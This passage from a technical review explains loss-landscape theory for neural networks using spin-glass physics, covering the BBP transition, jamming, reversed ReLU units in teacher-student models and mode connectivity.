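A weak term of this kind changes almost nothing, because the signal's direction is spread over all the eigenvectors. Above a critical strength, one eigenvalue separates from the semicircle, and its eigenvector points partly towards v. This is the BBP transition, named after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. Bonnaire and colleagues introduce it through the problem of detecting a hidden vector in a noisy matrix. For the p-spin Hessian it occurs at r = √(p(p−1)), and the separated eigenvalue lies at

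−pu − r − p(p−1)/r.

At the threshold, −pu equals 2√(p(p−1)), so the expression becomes −(r − √(p(p−1)))²/r, which is negative as soon as the eigenvalue separates. A threshold minimum has no gap, so it then becomes a saddle with a single downhill direction, towards the signal. Deeper minima have a gap and stay stable up to larger r. For p = 3, the threshold minima become unstable at r = 2.45, while the deepest minima on the equator stay stable until r is about 2.91. According to the formulas of Ros and colleagues, r = 2.45 is also the signal strength at which the rugged region around the global minimum shrinks to a single smooth minimum.

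Between these two strengths, exponentially many bad minima remain below the threshold. They have little effect on descent from a random start, because it approaches the threshold from above and leaves it along the new downhill direction.

Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?*, identified this mechanism in a model where one observes the signal through both a noisy matrix and a noisy tensor. With noise variances Δ_2 for the matrix and Δ_p for the tensor, gradient flow should find the signal when

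1/Δ_2 > √((p−1)/Δ_p + 1/Δ_2).

The left side is the curvature due to the signal, and the right side is half the radius of the semicircle. For p = 3 and Δ_p = 1, the condition is 1/Δ_2 > 2.

They solved the dynamical equations on both sides of this value. At 1/Δ_2 = 1.5 and 1.9 the energy converged to the threshold. At 2.3 and 2.7 it levelled off near the threshold and then fell to the global minimum. At 2.3 the landscape still contains exponentially many bad minima, so successful descent does not show that a landscape is free of them. Direct simulations with N = 65,535 agreed well with the equations.

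The condition also follows from the dynamics alone, by asking whether a tiny overlap with the signal grows once the system is aging. Neither derivation is rigorous, and Sarao Mannelli and colleagues call the formula a conjecture. The approximate message passing algorithm does better than gradient flow here, recovering the signal whenever 1/Δ_2 > 1.

The escape takes longer in larger systems because the overlap grows exponentially from a smaller initial value. In the p = 3 model with a quadratic signal and r = 2.8, the growth rate near the threshold is 0.044. With a million variables, the overlap starts near 0.001 and needs roughly 160 units of time to become appreciable. The loss curve then has a plateau at the threshold, which someone who stopped training there would mistake for the final level.

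Kent-Dobias questions whether the minima that trap descent are at the threshold energy. The noise in the matrix-tensor model mixes degrees 2 and p, and in mixed models marginal minima occur over a range of energies. This objection affects the height of the plateau more than the condition for escape, which requires only that the trapping minima be marginal, whatever their energy.

### Solution sets when the loss can reach zero

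The p-spin energy has no natural floor, whereas a squared loss cannot fall below zero and reaches zero when the network fits every example. To model this, take n independent random functions V_1, …, V_n on the sphere, each with covariance q^p, and define the loss as

½ Σ (V_i(σ) − V_0)².

Each function stands for the network's output on one training example, and V_0 is the label shared by all examples. Reaching zero loss requires solving n equations at once. When solutions exist and n is less than N − 1, they form a continuous set of dimension N − 1 − n instead of isolated points.

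Kent-Dobias's calculation of the Euler characteristic, which gave the shattering energy for a single equation, also covers this case. With α = n/N equations per variable, separate pieces begin to outnumber holes in the solution set when V_0 exceeds

V_sh = E_∞ (1 + √(1−α))/(2√α).

V_sh√α tends to E_∞ as α tends to zero, so the threshold energy of the pure model is the one-equation limit of a boundary that depends on the amount of data per parameter.

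For p = 3 and a label one standard deviation from the mean output, the formulas give three ranges of α. Below 0.75, the solution set has many holes, but the parts nearest a random point are probably simple. Between 0.75 and 0.96, holes dominate everywhere. Above 0.96, separate pieces dominate. A model with twice as many variables as equations falls well inside the first range. This is the simplest reading of the Euler characteristic, but it doesn't prove that the set is connected or show whether descent finds a solution.

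The method needs equations, but a classifier's constraints are inequalities, since each example must lie on the correct side of a boundary by some margin. The resulting solution set has sharp edges and corners where the method fails. Kent-Dobias (2026), in *Structure of solutions to continuous constraint satisfaction problems*, instead counts spheres that fit inside the set. In D dimensions, a sphere of fixed radius is wedged in place when it touches D constraints, and a sphere of adjustable radius when it touches D + 1.

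The centres of these spheres are the branch points and ends of a graph that runs through the solution set. The graph must contain many loops if branch points vastly outnumber ends, and it resembles a tree if the numbers are comparable. Kent-Dobias applied the count to the spherical perceptron, a single artificial neuron with weights on a sphere, and found that its solution set has at least two topological regimes, depending on the margin and the amount of data.

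### Jamming and the transition to perfect fitting

As the number of examples per parameter grows, zero-loss solutions eventually disappear. *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape* (2018) compares this to packing ellipses that repel each other when they overlap. At low density the ellipses can avoid all overlaps, and the energy is zero. Above a critical density some overlap always remains, and the packing becomes rigid. An example the network fails to fit corresponds to an overlap, and adding parameters corresponds to lowering the density.

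The analogy is closest for the quadratic hinge loss. An example adds nothing to this loss if the network classifies it correctly by a sufficient margin, and otherwise adds the square of the shortfall. *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects loss landscape and generalization* (2018) uses this loss because cross-entropy blurs the transition. Cross-entropy reaches zero only when the weights become infinite, so the result depends on when training stops.

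Near the transition, the Hessian spectrum at the minima becomes critical, as it does at jamming. In the pure model, minima are marginal at a particular energy, whereas in jamming the critical behaviour depends on the ratio of parameters to data. The jamming account fits the measurements better, since aging in trained networks depended on whether they had spare parameters.

A solution may exist without descent reaching it. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, followed gradient flow in a network with m hidden units, whose output is

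(1/m) Σ a_i s(w_i·x),

where s is the activation function and each w_i has length 1. They replaced each example's error, as a function of the weights, with a Gaussian function of the same mean and covariance. The loss is then a sum of squared random functions, and equations like those of Cugliandolo and Kurchan describe its dynamics.

Suppose first that the labels are pure noise and all the second-layer weights a_i stay fixed at γ√m. With fewer than one example per first-layer weight, the equations predict a sharp transition at a critical γ. The training error levels off at a positive value when γ is below this point and reaches zero when γ is above it. The second-layer weights must be large because the network's output is an average over m units and would otherwise be too small to match random labels.

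The positive final error resembles the threshold of the pure model, since gradient flow stops there without reaching zero. When the second layer is also trained, the error no longer stays at this level. Over times proportional to m, γ slowly increases, while the first-layer weights adjust quickly and keep the error close to the level for the current γ. This level falls as γ grows, and the error reaches zero when γ reaches its critical value. It is not known whether the error follows the falling level exactly in the limit of large m.

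If the second-layer weights a_i in this network start at a size independent of m, then at times of order √m each hidden unit moves like a mixed spherical spin glass, coupled to the others only through the common value of the a_i. The training error hardly changes during this stage. It falls later, at times of order m, when the second-layer weights have grown. Simulations of actual two-layer networks trained with SGD matched these predictions well, despite the Gaussian approximation behind them.

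If the labels contain a pattern as well as noise and the second-layer weights start small, the network learns the pattern early, in a time that does not depend on m, and the training and test errors stay close together. At times of order m it begins to fit the noise and the test error rises, so the network can lose what it has learned as the training loss approaches zero.

### Discrete loss levels from interchangeable hidden units

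Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, leaves a network's output unchanged, a symmetry that the pure model's random couplings lack. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) studied the effect of this symmetry in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, using a model without random couplings or a finite data set. A teacher network adds up the outputs of M ReLU units with perpendicular weight vectors, and a student with K units learns to imitate it. The loss is half the squared difference between their outputs, averaged over Gaussian inputs. When K is at least M, the lowest possible loss is zero.

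They followed gradient flow from 10,000 random starts with M = 17. The final losses clustered at a few discrete levels. Each level corresponds to a number k_1 of student units that point against the teacher's vectors instead of along them:

| Units pointing the wrong way, k_1 | K = 17 | K = 18 | K = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
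| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

A reversed unit, which points exactly opposite to its teacher vector, can be stable because a ReLU output is half linear and half symmetric: ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2. The reversed unit computes ReLU(−z), which has the correct |z| part and differs from the target only by z. With K = 17, the 16 other units can supply the missing z if each adds one-eighth of the reversed unit's teacher vector to its own weights. Huang and colleagues call this adjustment compensation. A rough calculation shows that it reduces the loss from 0.5 to about 0.03. To reach the correct direction, the reversed unit would have to shrink or rotate through positions where it no longer reproduces |z|, so the loss would rise first.

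Adding a single unit removes the minima with k_1 = 1. An extra unit with zero weights leaves the output unchanged but adds new directions to move in, so a small perturbation lets the system escape. The wider network still has some minima with two or more reversed units, but these appear only in that network and are not just the old minima with an idle unit added.

With two extra units, almost every run in the table above reaches zero loss. In a second table from the same paper, however, only 77.50 per cent of gradient descent runs do so at K = 19, rising to 99.48 per cent when the output weights are trained too. About 19 per cent of the K = 18 runs in the first table are also unclassified. Extra units clearly suppress the traps for M = 17, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

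One can distinguish these levels from the p-spin band by increasing the size of the system. In the pure model, the gap in energy density between the lowest minima shrinks as 1/N, so the levels merge into a continuous band, and runs from random starts end at nearly the same energy density. In the ReLU model, the equations for the levels do not involve the number of inputs, so adding inputs increases the number of weights but leaves the levels apart, and runs still end at different levels. This might help explain why Kerr Winter and Janssen's small networks reached such different losses from different initial weights, although nobody has counted reversed units in those networks.

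### Connected valleys

Larger networks seem to have a simpler landscape near zero loss. In 2018, two groups independently found that they could join separately trained networks by a path of low loss, a property called mode connectivity. The path is usually curved. In *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026), the straight line between two solutions crosses a high barrier, but the loss stays flat along a simple curve between them. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reports a path between two transformers trained on addition modulo 97, along which the accuracy never falls below 99.85 per cent. The claim that the whole low-loss region is connected is still a conjecture in that paper.

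Such paths are central to Huang and Deng's (2026) review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*. They describe the loss landscape of over-parameterised networks as "percolating wide valleys" instead of separate basins, and note that the assumptions behind the spin-glass analogy remain unverified for practical architectures.

Their theoretical support is a theorem by Nguyen about sublevel sets, each of which contains all the weights whose loss is at or below a given value. Nguyen proved that every such set is connected in sufficiently over-parameterised deep networks with piecewise linear activations, which rules out isolated valleys with poor minima at the bottom. Having enough parameters to fit the target does not guarantee this, since the ReLU student with one extra unit still has poor local minima.

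Over-parameterised networks have connected solutions close to the lowest possible loss, whereas in the pure model with p ≥ 3, barriers proportional to N separate the deepest minima. A path between two trained networks along which the loss stayed low, but not close to the minimum, would not by itself contradict the pure model. Descent in that model stops just above the threshold energy, where the set of configurations at a given energy may still be connected.

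Huang and Deng attribute the valleys to symmetries, which can be only part of the explanation. Swapping units produces separate copies of a solution without creating a continuous path between them. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. This symmetry is continuous, but it gives only one flat direction per hidden unit, and a unit with 1000 inputs has over 1000 weights. Having more parameters than examples, as in the random-equation model, accounts for many more flat directions. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) points to singular learning theory, which studies models in which many parameter settings produce the same output, for a more general explanation.

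Even when a valley is connected, training may not move along it. In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) measured the curvature along low-loss paths between networks trained on CIFAR-10. The loss stayed nearly constant, but the curvature rose sharply away from the endpoints. When they started SGD partway along a path and confined it to the path, it drifted back to the nearest endpoint, even where the loss increased slightly. The drift was faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, both of which make the gradient noisier.

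Their explanation uses a valley with a level floor and walls that vary in steepness. If the loss is ½g(y)x², where y is the position along the valley and x is the distance from its floor, noise of temperature T keeps x fluctuating. The average force along y then equals the force from an added energy of (T/2) log g(y). (The paper's version omits the factor ½.) Doubling the curvature in 100 directions would create an effective barrier of about 35T, which noise at that temperature would almost never cross. For networks that share the first part of their training, these effective barriers persist after the barriers in the loss have disappeared.

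Zecchina and Perrupato (2026), in *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions*, emphasize rare regions where solutions are unusually dense and connect these regions with whether an algorithm can find a solution. On that view, the solutions that training reaches can differ from the typical solution.
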